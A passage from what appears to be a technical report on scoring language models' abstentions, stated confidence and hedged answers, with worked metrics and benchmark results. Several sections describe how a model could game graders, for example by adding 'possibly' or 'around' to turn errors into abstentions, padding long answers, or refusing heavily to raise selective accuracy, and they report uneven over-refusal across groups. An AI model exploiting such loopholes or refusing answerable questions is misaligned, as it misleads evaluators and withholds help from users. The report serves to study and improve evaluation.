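Neither area measures self-knowledge alone. A model that knows more gets a better area even if it ranks its answers at random, so reports should give accuracy and AUROC alongside the areas. The areas also don't show which model is more useful as released. Ravikumar notes that answering that question requires setting penalties for errors and abstentions but doesn't require matching coverage.

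### Drawing the curve for a chatbot

A chatbot usually has no visible cut-off. It answers some questions and abstains on others, which gives a single point instead of a curve. A tester can do the following to compare it with a model that answers more.

1. Ask every question as usual and record the coverage and selective accuracy.
2. Ask every question again with an instruction always to give a best guess. The accuracy of these forced answers is what random abstention would achieve.
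3. Get a confidence score for each forced answer and rank the answers by it, breaking ties at random.
4. Keep the other model's most confident answers up to the first model's coverage, and compare the two selective accuracies.

The third step is the expensive one. The table lists the main signals.

| Confidence signal | What the tester needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Access to those probabilities | Almost none |
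| P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true | Access to probabilities | One short query per question |
| Semantic entropy, or how much repeated answers differ in meaning | Repeated answers | Several answers per question, and a comparison of their meanings |
| Probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity | The model's internals, and answers already marked right or wrong | Training once, then almost none |
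| A second model's disagreement | Another model | A run of that model on each answer |

Companies often hide the probabilities and internals of their best models. Evaluators can still estimate a model's confidence by comparing repeated answers, using a second model, or asking the chatbot how sure it is. Wen and colleagues also describe using an open model's probabilities as a stand-in for those of a closed one.

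Uncertainty signals that take little compute can be poor at identifying wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues ranked the answers of three small open models on three sets of factual questions. When they used word probabilities to decide which answers to withhold, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong on average, compared with 85% when they used semantic entropy. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that when MMLU answers were ranked by a second model's disagreement, the most confident fifth were almost all correct, while the answering model's own uncertainty did little better than chance.

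The same confidence signal can also suit one model better than another. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 across nine open models. The choice of signal matters for a single model too. Geifman and El-Yaniv found that an image classifier's error rate at 60% coverage was 10% with one confidence score and more than 20% with another. A curve therefore depends on both the model and the signal, and a chatbot may do worse at matched coverage only because the signal ranked its answers badly. Testers can make the comparison fairer by trying two or three signals on each model and reporting the best for each, provided they choose it using a separate set of questions.

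Instructing a model to guess may change what it writes even where it would have answered anyway, for example by making it reason less carefully. The tester can check this by comparing the model's accuracy in both runs on the questions it answered voluntarily. If the two accuracies differ much, the forced run measures a different behaviour. Pipal and colleagues found that every change of wording that made the models decline less often also made their labels less accurate. That may only mean that the extra names they labelled were harder, and a similar check would show whether this was the reason.

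Some models keep abstaining even when told not to. The tester then has only the part of the curve below the model's usual coverage, and has to reduce the other models' coverage to match. This works well for a model that answers half the questions. But MiniCPM5-1B gave a full answer to at most 2.5% of the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, so matching its coverage would leave no more than 150 answers per model to compare.

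### When the better model simply knows more

A model can win at matched coverage by choosing better which questions to answer, or by knowing more of the answers. Zhang and colleagues separate the two for a model trained to abstain, by comparing it with the same model before that training. At coverage c, its selective risk is

r = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis.

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers the training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the original model got wrong. With the Guesser as the original model, the Selective model has r₀ = 0.5, c = 0.6, G_ans = 0 and G_dis = 35/40, which gives the 25% risk. If abstention is random, G_dis equals r₀, and the risk stays at r₀.

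They applied this comparison to TruthRL, a training method that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and scores abstentions in between. On TriviaQA quiz questions, one model trained this way answered 73% of the questions and got 16% of those wrong. The original model got 22% wrong when semantic entropy was used to select the same share of questions for it to answer. The trained models did better because their answers were more accurate, not because they were better at choosing when to abstain. Across all nine combinations of model and test, 84% of their abstentions fell on questions the original model got wrong, compared with 85% for the original model with semantic entropy.

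Another method, R-Tuning, teaches a model to say it doesn't know on questions it has failed before. On average, 29% of the R-Tuned models' answers were wrong. The original models, limited to the same share of questions by a semantic entropy cut-off, were wrong in only 24% of their answers. The tests covered only small models and short factual questions, so the result may not carry over to the largest chatbots. But it shows that a model that abstains often can be worse at choosing when to abstain than an ordinary model with a cut-off.

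### Weak subjects behind a good average

Two models with the same overall coverage may still answer questions on different subjects. For example, on a test with 50 history questions and 50 pharmacology questions, a model might answer 48 of the history questions, 46 of them correctly, and two of the pharmacology questions, one correctly. Its selective accuracy would be 94% at 50% coverage. A hospital that bought the model because of that score would get answers to only 4% of its drug questions, and half of those answers would be wrong.

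*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on five data sets of images and text. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, cutting the overall share of questions answered from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the worst group of sentences and from 77% to 95% on the next worst. On CelebA, a set of portraits, accuracy on the worst group fell. The classifiers had learned shortcuts, such as linking hair colour with gender. They were confidently wrong about people who didn't fit the pattern, so discarding unconfident answers didn't remove those errors.

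Jones and colleagues also used a version of the random baseline for groups. It keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system but picks them without regard to group. The real systems did worse than this baseline on the worst-performing group, so abstention mainly helped the groups on which the systems were already more accurate.

*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) tested language models on solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, after warning them that some might have no solution. Three multilingual models spotted the unsolvable problems about equally often in each language, but wrongly declared more of the solvable ones unsolvable in French and Greek than in English. Greek speakers would have received fewer correct answers without being better protected from errors.

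Missing answers can also distort whatever someone calculates from the rest. In the voter study, Haiku disproportionately answered "Unknown" for older Black voters. A researcher using its labels would have overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years. Wrong labels caused part of that error, and missing labels caused the rest. Abstention can also hide bias. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one common measure of stereotyping may be near zero simply because the models mostly abstained on the ambiguous questions it uses.

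Refusal rates also vary between groups, for reasons that may have nothing to do with knowledge. In *VISTA* (2026), the image-reading model Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of requests about pictures of Asian people and 49% of those about pictures of Middle Eastern people. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Gemini refused 98% of the questions in German when they were brief, but only 13% when they came with full context. If a grader marks such refusals as "not attempted", the differences in refusal rates will look like differences in self-knowledge.

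Ravikumar recommends reporting the abstention rate and selective accuracy for each group, on questions of equal difficulty. A high abstention rate in one language is appropriate if the model is less able to answer correctly in it, but a fault if the model could answer the questions as well as in other languages. Selective accuracy helps distinguish the two cases. If it is much higher in the group with more abstentions, the model is probably abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly for that group.

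A developer can go further and set a separate cut-off for each group, though this can leave many more questions unanswered. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tried to keep small models' errors on school science questions below 10% of the answers given. A single cut-off broke that limit in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions changed. When the mix stayed the same, a single cut-off broke the limit for Qwen3-4B in 11% of 500 trials, while separate cut-offs for each level of difficulty kept the model within it in all 500. But the separate cut-offs also reduced the share of questions the model answered from 85% to 48%.

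## Scoring stated confidence and hedged answers

A risk–coverage curve uses confidence scores only to rank a model's answers. A model that attached 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one would have a perfect curve, but users would think its wrong answers were almost certainly right. When a model tells users how sure it is, in numbers or in words, testers also have to check whether that confidence is accurate. The most common check can give a perfect score to a model that states the same confidence in every answer.

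### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar stated confidence and finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of those gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

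ECE = sum over groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|.

Suppose two models answer the same 200 questions and each gets 120 right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% confidence for 100 of its answers, of which 85 are right, and 30% for the other 100, of which 35 are right. Model A's calibration error is zero because its confidence matches its accuracy. Model B's calibration error is 0.05 because its confidence is five percentage points off in both groups.

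By this measure the Doubter is the better model, but its 60% confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Someone who relied only on the answers the Sorter gave with 90% confidence would have 100 answers, 15 of them wrong. A random 100 of the Doubter's answers would contain about 40 errors.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does distinguish the Doubter from the Sorter. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Each of the Doubter's right answers contributes 0.4², or 0.16, and each wrong one contributes 0.6², or 0.36, so its score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The Sorter averages 0.13 on its confident half and 0.23 on its doubtful half, for an overall score of 0.18.

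The Brier score splits into three parts: reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

| | Doubter | Sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | **0** | 0.05 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | **0** | 0.0025 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | **0.0625** |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | **0.18** |

Despite its name, reliability measures error. It is the average squared gap between stated confidence and accuracy within each group. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Both of the Sorter's groups are 25 points from the overall accuracy of 60%, so its resolution is 0.25², or 0.0625. Uncertainty is a(1 − a), where a is the overall accuracy, and it is the same for both models because they got the same number of questions right.

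The Doubter has no resolution. The Sorter's fault is also much easier to fix. A developer could replace every "90%" with "85%" and every "30%" with "35%", which would remove the calibration error and lower the Brier score to 0.1775. Relabelling can't help the Doubter, which gives every answer the same confidence and so can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the answers. If all the answers go into one group, the Sorter's average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its calibration error is zero. Very small groups can make the error look too large. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 60% confidence, its accuracy on them will differ from 60% by about 12 points on average, purely by chance. A published calibration error should therefore include the number of groups and the number of answers. The Brier score doesn't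 depend on grouping because the tester computes it answer by answer.

### Proper scoring rules and what they leave open

The Brier score is an example of a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating its true belief. If a model believes its answer has probability p of being right but states q, its expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

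The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. The second is zero only when q equals p, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the expected score. If a model is 90% confident but hedges by stating 60%, its expected score doubles from 0.09 to 0.18.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If a tester used the plain gap between confidence and outcome instead of its square, a model that is 60% sure would have an expected gap of 0.48 if it reported 60% and only 0.40 if it reported 100%, so the rule would reward overconfidence. Calibration error has a different flaw, because both an honest model and the Doubter can get a perfect score.

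However, the guarantee covers only the stated confidence, and a model also chooses its answer. A model that deliberately gives an absurd answer to every question with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of 0. A model that gets 5% of questions right and always states 5% confidence scores 0.0475, far better than the Sorter. Both are versions of the silent model from the earlier sections. A tester can fix this by subtracting the Brier score from accuracy, which gives the Sorter 0.42, the Doubter 0.36, the 5% model 0.0025 and the absurd model 0. Some researchers also use this combined score as a reward in training. An answer with probability p of being right, honestly stated, adds p² on average, so a model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability.

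A second problem arises if the tester scores confidence only on the questions a model chose to answer. Suppose each of the three models from the first section gives all its answers a confidence equal to their average accuracy: 50% for the Guesser, 75% for the Selective model and 100% for the Refuser. All three have a calibration error of zero. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.25, 0.19 and 0, so the Refuser gets the best score after answering only five easy questions out of 100. Treating each abstention as an empty answer with 0% confidence would make the problem worse, because each abstention would earn a perfect score.

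Ravikumar recommends reporting calibration error and the Brier score beside accuracy, and applying a proper score to "commitments", the answers a model gives. The proposal also requires showing how many questions the model declined. Without that number, readers couldn't tell whether the model had raised its score by declining questions. A simpler method is to ask for a confidence level on every question. For the confidence part of SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues told the models to give their best guess and a confidence from 0% to 100%, so that a model that didn't know the answer could give a low confidence instead of dropping out of the calculation.

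They found that the models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but consistently overstated it. They then asked each question 100 times and measured confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four OpenAI models they tested, this share roughly equalled the accuracy. So the consistency of the model's answers could be a better guide to its uncertainty than the confidence it stated, and a poor result for stated confidence doesn't prove that a model has no usable information about how likely it is to be right.

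### Sets that always contain the truth

A system can return a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a percentage. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, uses questions with known answers to choose a cut-off for which answers to include, so that the sets will contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, on similar questions. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but this report uses "hit rate" to avoid confusion with the share of questions answered.

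When a system can answer with a set of options, its hit rate is the share of questions for which the set includes the correct answer. On a four-option test, a system that always answers "A, B, C or D" has a hit rate of 100% but gives the user no information. A system can also meet a 90% target exactly by listing all four options on 90% of the questions and none on the rest. Reports therefore need to give the size of the sets along with the hit rate.

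| On 100 four-option questions | Hit rate | Average set size | Credit shared among options |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four options every time | **100%** | 4.0 | 25 |
| All four on 90 questions, none on 10 | 90% | 3.6 | 22.5 |
| One option on 60, two on 30, four on 10 | 91% | **1.6** | **70** |

In the third row, the truth is in 54 of the 60 single answers, 27 of the 30 pairs and all ten of the full lists. The last column gives 1/k of a point for a set of k options that includes the right one. Under that rule, a longer list never has a higher expected score than the likeliest option alone, because its expected score is the average probability of the options listed. This discourages padding, but it also gives a model that is honestly unsure no reason to list more than one option. A tester who wants models to produce useful sets should fix the hit rate and look for the smallest sets, much as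 the previous section fixed the share of questions answered and looked for the fewest errors.

### Grading hedges in prose

Most hedges are less explicit. "Weghorst or van Dijk" gives two possible answers, "October 2018" covers 31 dates, and "possibly Weghorst" gives one answer without a percentage. A grader with only a few categories must decide whether to treat such replies as attempts, partial answers or abstentions.

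The table scores seven replies to a SimpleQA question asking when *Cry Pretty* was certified gold (October 23, 2018). A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. In the "attempt" column, the grader ignores expressions of doubt and marks a reply wrong unless it gives the one right date or abstains outright. In the "partial" column, a hedged or vague reply earns half a point if it is compatible with the truth. In the "abstention" column, every hedged or vague reply counts as no answer.

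| Reply | Attempt | Partial | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| "October 23, 2018" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "October 23, 2018, but I can make mistakes, so please check" | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| "Possibly October 23, 2018" | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| "Either October 23 or November 6, 2018" | −1 | ½ | 0 |
| "October 2018" | −1 | ½ | 0 |
| "Possibly May 4, 2019" | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 | **2** | 1 |
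| Wrong answers | 3 | 1 | **0** |

The same replies contain three errors, one or none, depending on the rule. Treating hedges as abstentions is the easiest rule to exploit, since a model can avoid errors by adding "possibly" to any answer it is unsure of. This rule also discards a correct date because of a routine disclaimer. Treating hedges as attempts prevents that exploit but gives no credit for honest doubt: "Possibly May 4, 2019" is penalized as much as the same date stated flatly. Kalai and colleagues make this complaint about right-or-wrong grading in general. Partial credit is a compromise, but it would also reward "some time this century", which is compatible with the truth, unless the credit shrinks as replies get vaguer. The 1/k rule reduces credit in this way, so "October 2018" is worth about 3% of a point.

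Real benchmarks mix these rules. SimpleQA, for example, treats "possibly X" as an attempt, marks a list of candidates wrong, and classes a vague reply that is compatible with the correct answer as "not attempted".

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a cleaned-up set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, changed the grading rule for answers that list several candidates. Both the old and new grading instructions include a sample reply that gives three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters without choosing one. The original grader should mark this reply wrong, while the new one should mark it "not attempted". The new rule lets a model mention several candidates if it eventually commits to one, which the grader then marks as right or wrong.

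Haas and colleagues wanted to ensure that models gained nothing by listing several guesses, so their new rule counts such a list as an abstention. This works for accuracy, because the list earns no credit. But on any measure that counts errors, the rule makes listing guesses less risky than before. A model that is unsure which of three names is right makes an error if it picks a wrong one, but only abstains if it lists all three.

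Both sets of instructions also contain a smaller loophole for numbers. If a paper has 120,000 citations, the answer "100k" is graded as wrong, but "around 100k" is graded as "not attempted", so adding one word turns an error into an abstention. "More than 50k" is also graded as "not attempted", although it is true.

Graders don't apply such rules uniformly, either. To find inconsistencies, Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark each reply ten times, with a setting that makes its output more variable, and read the replies whose marks varied most. Some were nearly right numbers. Others were soft refusals. Asked how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied at length that he had been there "for a very long time" but that the show gave no exact figure. The reference answer is seven. The revised instructions include more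 examples of evasive replies and state an acceptable range for each numerical answer.

A model trained against such a grader could learn to write replies that the grader misclassifies. Anyone who uses a grader to choose or train a model should read a sample of the replies it marks as abstentions.

Some qualifications are part of the answer and don't express doubt. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores chatbots on five criteria. One is transparency, which includes whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion. On questions where the rules differ between the four nations of the UK, several models gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere. The correct reply to such a question is conditional, such as "It depends on whether you live in Scotland". A grader that penalised every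 conditional statement as a hedge would score that reply below the incorrect single answer.

### Hedging rates on the FACTS leaderboard

Google's FACTS leaderboard reports a "hedging rate" beside accuracy on two of its four tests (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Leaderboard*). FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that models must answer from memory, chosen to reflect what many people ask about. All the answers are in Wikipedia, but five open models answered none of the questions correctly during selection. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions and gives every model the same search engine.

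The hedging rate in FACTS Parametric is the share of replies that the grader marks "not attempted", so it mostly measures what this report calls abstention. The benchmark uses a slightly modified version of the SimpleQA grading scheme, so a model that begins every answer with "I think" can still have a hedging rate of zero.

The table gives six of the 15 models in the December 2025 FACTS Parametric results, all of which now have successors. The wrong answers and net scores are calculated from the published percentages, and the wrong answers include any replies that the grader couldn't classify.

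| | Correct | Wrong | Hedging rate | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | **76.4%** | 22.2% | 1.4% | **77.6%** | **54** |
| o3 | 57.0% | 41.1% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% | −25 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 39.8% | 31.3% | 42.2% | −11 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | **16.4%** | 67.6% | 49.6% | 0 |

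The main measure is accuracy, which puts o3 ahead of GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues use this pair to show the trade-off, since GPT-5 declines far more questions and has better selective accuracy. Per hundred questions, GPT-5 gives about one fewer right answer than o3 and ten fewer wrong ones, a difference nearly any user would accept. Similarly, Claude 4.5 Opus beats Claude 4.5 Sonnet on accuracy by less than two points but makes 16 more errors per hundred questions.

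GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus decline almost the same share of questions, but 64% of GPT-5's answers are right, compared with only 36% of Opus's. The hedging rate is useful alongside the other columns, but alone it wouldn't have revealed this difference.

The overall FACTS score averages accuracy across the four tests, so it favours guessing over abstaining, as any plain accuracy score does. GPT-5 mini ranks 14th of the 15 models on Parametric accuracy but seventh on net score.

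On FACTS Search, Claude 4.5 Sonnet has the highest selective accuracy, 89.7%, with a hedging rate of 22.2%. Gemini 3 Pro has 87.6% with a hedging rate of 4.4%. The previous section's method shows that this two-point lead means little. To match Sonnet's share of questions answered, Gemini would have to withhold about 18 more answers per hundred questions. If four of those 18 were wrong, its selective accuracy would match Sonnet's. Withholding 18 answers at random would remove about two wrong ones, so even a weak confidence signal would probably be enough to remove four.

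### Whether hedges follow real uncertainty

These graders ignore hedges, so a tester who wants to know whether a model's hedges mean anything has to examine them separately. One way is to treat each phrase like a percentage and measure how often answers with that phrase are right. If a model is right 85% of the time when it states something flatly and 35% of the time when it says "I think", its wording separates stronger answers from weaker ones, as the Sorter does. If it is right 60% of the time in both cases, "I think" gives the reader no information about whether an answer is right.

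In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate a model's answers were when it used each of a range of confidence phrases. The accuracy for a given phrase was fairly stable within one kind of question but became inconsistent when the questions came from a different data set. A user therefore can't learn what "fairly confident" means from a model's answers about history and then apply it to medicine. For the same reason, a tester shouldn't use one fixed table to convert phrases into percentages for a Brier score.

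A tester can also compare a model's hedges with its own uncertainty instead of with the truth, by asking the same question many times and checking whether the model hedges more when its answers vary. The two comparisons can give different results. A model that has learned a common myth may state the same false answer flatly every time, so its wording matches its own certainty but misleads the reader. In *MetaFaith* (2025), Liu, Yona and colleagues tested many models this second way and found that their hedging largely failed to match their uncertainty. Simply prompting the models to express uncertainty helped only a little, and some techniques for making confidence match accuracy made it match the models' own uncertainty less well.

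These results are a reason not to give a model credit for the number of hedges in its replies. A developer can raise that number by adding a line to the prompt, and the new hedges may fall on right and wrong answers alike. Evaluators should instead reward the difference in accuracy between hedged and unhedged answers, which resolution measures. They should also report how many answers were hedged and how many were not, because a model that hedges 99 answers out of 100 and gets the other one right can have a large difference in accuracy but still be of little use.

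### Precision and recall in long answers

A biography or a medical explanation contains dozens of claims, so marking the whole text right or wrong is a poor measure of its accuracy. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used alternative. It breaks a text into short individual claims, checks each against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the text's precision, which is the share of claims that the source supports.

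Precision doesn't penalize omitted claims, just as selective accuracy doesn't penalize abstentions. A biography of Marie Curie has a precision of 100% if its only claims are that she was a physicist and was born in Warsaw. A developer can raise the score by making the model write less or stick to well-known facts.

Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues (2024) added recall in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced the LongFact set of prompts. Nobody can list every true thing a text might have included, so they choose a number K of true claims that a reader would want. If a text makes S supported claims out of T, then

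precision = S/T, recall = S/K (but never more than 1), and F1@K = the harmonic mean of the two.

The score is zero if no claim is supported. The table shows the scores for three invented biographies with K set at 40 and at 64, one of the values the paper uses.

| | True claims | False claims | Precision | F1@40 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two safe sentences | 2 | 0 | **100%** | 10% | 6% |
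| Careful biography | 36 | 4 | 90% | **90%** | 69% |
| Padded biography | 64 | 36 | 64% | 78% | **78%** |

Recall keeps the score of the two safe sentences low at either value of K, but which of the other two texts scores higher depends on K. At K = 64, the padded text scores higher than the careful one, although it contains nine times as many false claims.

The reason is the same as for the SimpleQA F-score. Until a text has K true claims, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), so adding a claim raises the score on average if the claim's chance of being true is more than half the current score. For the careful biography at K = 64, that threshold is about 35%. Once the text has K true claims, recall can't rise, and another claim helps only if it is more likely to be true than the average claim already there. F1@K therefore rewards padding when K is larger than readers want and brevity when K is too small.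 Publishing the score at several values of K, along with the numbers of true and false claims, lets readers choose the score for the length they want.

Neither measure handles vagueness well. "She was born in the nineteenth century" and "She was born on November 7, 1867" each count as one supported claim, so a model that replaced every date with a century would keep its recall and probably improve its precision. Hedged claims raise a similar problem, because the program that splits the text must classify "she may have met Einstein in 1909" as asserting either a meeting or only the possibility of one.

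FACTS Multimodal, the part of the leaderboard with questions about images, sets a separate standard for each question. People wrote a list of facts for each image and marked the essential ones. A judge model then checks whether a reply covers the essential facts (recall) and whether it avoids contradicting the list, common knowledge or the image (precision). A reply counts as accurate only if it passes both checks, so an empty reply would fail because it leaves out the essential facts, even though it contradicts nothing.

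The two checks rank the leading models differently. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts in 68.4% of its replies and avoided contradictions in 57.3%. GPT-5 covered the facts in 59.9% and avoided contradictions in 64.7%. Their accuracies were close, at 46.1% and 44.1%. Grok 4 covered nearly as much as GPT-5 but avoided contradictions in only 32.0% of its replies, and its accuracy was 25.7%.

Under this scheme, a model can score better by leaving out a doubtful detail. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a model describes a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet and covers all four essential facts. It then adds an unnecessary sentence saying that the artist's signature appears in small white text in the corner of the mural. The name is in black text below the mural, and this error makes the reply fail. A fixed K would have rewarded the attempt if the model had a reasonable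 chance of being right.

This method counts one trivial slip as much as a reply that is wrong throughout, so the score depends heavily on the judge. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators, the annotators had also found only 63% of the contradictions it flagged. The judge therefore probably failed some sound replies, and longer answers give it more sentences to misjudge.

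## Setting a price for wrong answers and for withheld answers

Every score described so far assigns a value to errors and abstentions, even if its designers never thought of it that way. Plain accuracy gives zero points for both. The net score subtracts a point for an error and nothing for an abstention. A designer who chooses these two values deliberately can work out how sure a model should be before it answers, and can compare the values with how much errors and non-answers harm users.

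### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and an abstention scores zero. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. That is more than zero when

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. It is 50% when L = 1, 75% when L = 3 and 90% when L = 9. Researchers usually credit the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 analysed when a pattern-recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it.

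If an abstention loses c points, answering pays when p − (1 − p)L is greater than −c. The threshold becomes

t = (L − c) / (1 + L).

With a wrong-answer penalty of L = 3, an abstention penalty of c = 0.2 lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 70%, so a model that is 72% confident should now answer. If c is as large as L, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. This is true of plain accuracy, which sets both penalties to zero, so an abstention scores the same as an error.

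Ravikumar points out that any three rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions reduce to a single confidence threshold. For example, a wrong-answer penalty of L = 3 with an abstention charge of c = 0.2 ranks models in the same order as a penalty of 2.33 with no abstention charge, because both have a threshold of 70%. The abstention charge therefore lowers the relative penalty for errors and doesn't create a new kind of ranking. It is still useful because a designer can estimate the harm from an error and the harm from a non-answer separately. The equivalence holds only if every abstention carries the same charge.

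As the first section showed, at L = 3 a penalty of a tenth of a point is enough to put the Selective model ahead of the Refuser. The table gives scores on 100 questions for these two and also for the Guesser and a program that never answers. It also adds a higher penalty.

| | c = 0 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Selective | 0 | **−4** | **−8** |
| Refuser | **5** | −4.5 | −14 |
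| Never answers | 0 | −10 | −20 |

The Refuser leads only if the penalty for each abstention, c, is very small. It abstains 55 more times than the Selective model and leads by 5 points before abstentions are penalized, so it falls behind once c exceeds 5/55, or about 0.09.

A charge can also reverse the order of two of the three leading models on AA-Omniscience v1.1, where Artificial Analysis has no penalty for abstaining. By the shares worked out earlier, Gemini 4 Carbon gave no full answer to about 37 questions in a hundred and Claude Fable 5.1 to about 10. Their net scores are 54 and 46. If each non-answer costs c, the scores become 54 − 37c and 46 − 10c, which are equal when c is about 0.30. Carbon leads below that charge and Fable above it. (This treats partial answers like abstentions, and rounding in the published figures could move the crossover by several hundredths.)

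Neither ranking is inflated if c matches the harm a non-answer does. For someone with a search engine open in another tab, a non-answer wastes a few seconds, so c might be 0.05 and Carbon deserves its lead. For a shop that loses customers whenever its chatbot can't help, c might be 0.5, and a ranking with no penalty for non-answers would overrate Carbon. L matters too. If an error does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable comes out ahead only when c exceeds about 1.6.

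### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, whose paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, trace hallucination partly to how models first learn and partly to how developers score them. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Some facts follow no pattern. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, a model at this stage will get such facts wrong at a rate at least about equal to the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

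Later training can correct much of this, but developers choose their data, methods and models partly by accuracy scores, which reward guessing. Of ten prominent benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. The suggested score is 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some hallucinations. The researchers therefore doubt that more hallucination tests will help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

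The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but the size of its effect on real models is less certain. Hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early chatbots, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, even though accuracy dominated the leaderboards throughout. Ravikumar raises the same objection to his own proposals, noting that several companies have improved their models' abstention by training them for honesty, without any change to the benchmarks. Developers can evidently overcome some of the incentive that accuracy scores create.

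### Telling the model the price

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state how errors and abstentions will be scored. Most test questions have closed rubrics, which leave this out, so they don't indicate how cautious a model should be. Two models with equal knowledge can then get different scores because one guesses more often when uncertain.

Some human exams already work this way. OpenAI's 2025 version of the paper lists several that took off marks for wrong answers and told students so in advance, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. That version also mistakenly pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2. The formula gives 3, which the *Nature* version uses, so anyone copying the 2025 prompt should correct the penalty.

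In a comparison of two small OpenAI models, changing the instructions changed which one had the higher accuracy. On SimpleQA with a closed rubric, o4-mini again beat the more cautious GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its extra answers added about 6 right and 56 wrong per hundred questions. Most of its abstentions had therefore been sensible for any user who minds an error even a fifth as much as they value a right answer. Its low accuracy under the first prompt had partly reflected caution.

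The main experiment tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues ran all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with and without a consistency check. In the check, the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

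Each pair in the table gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
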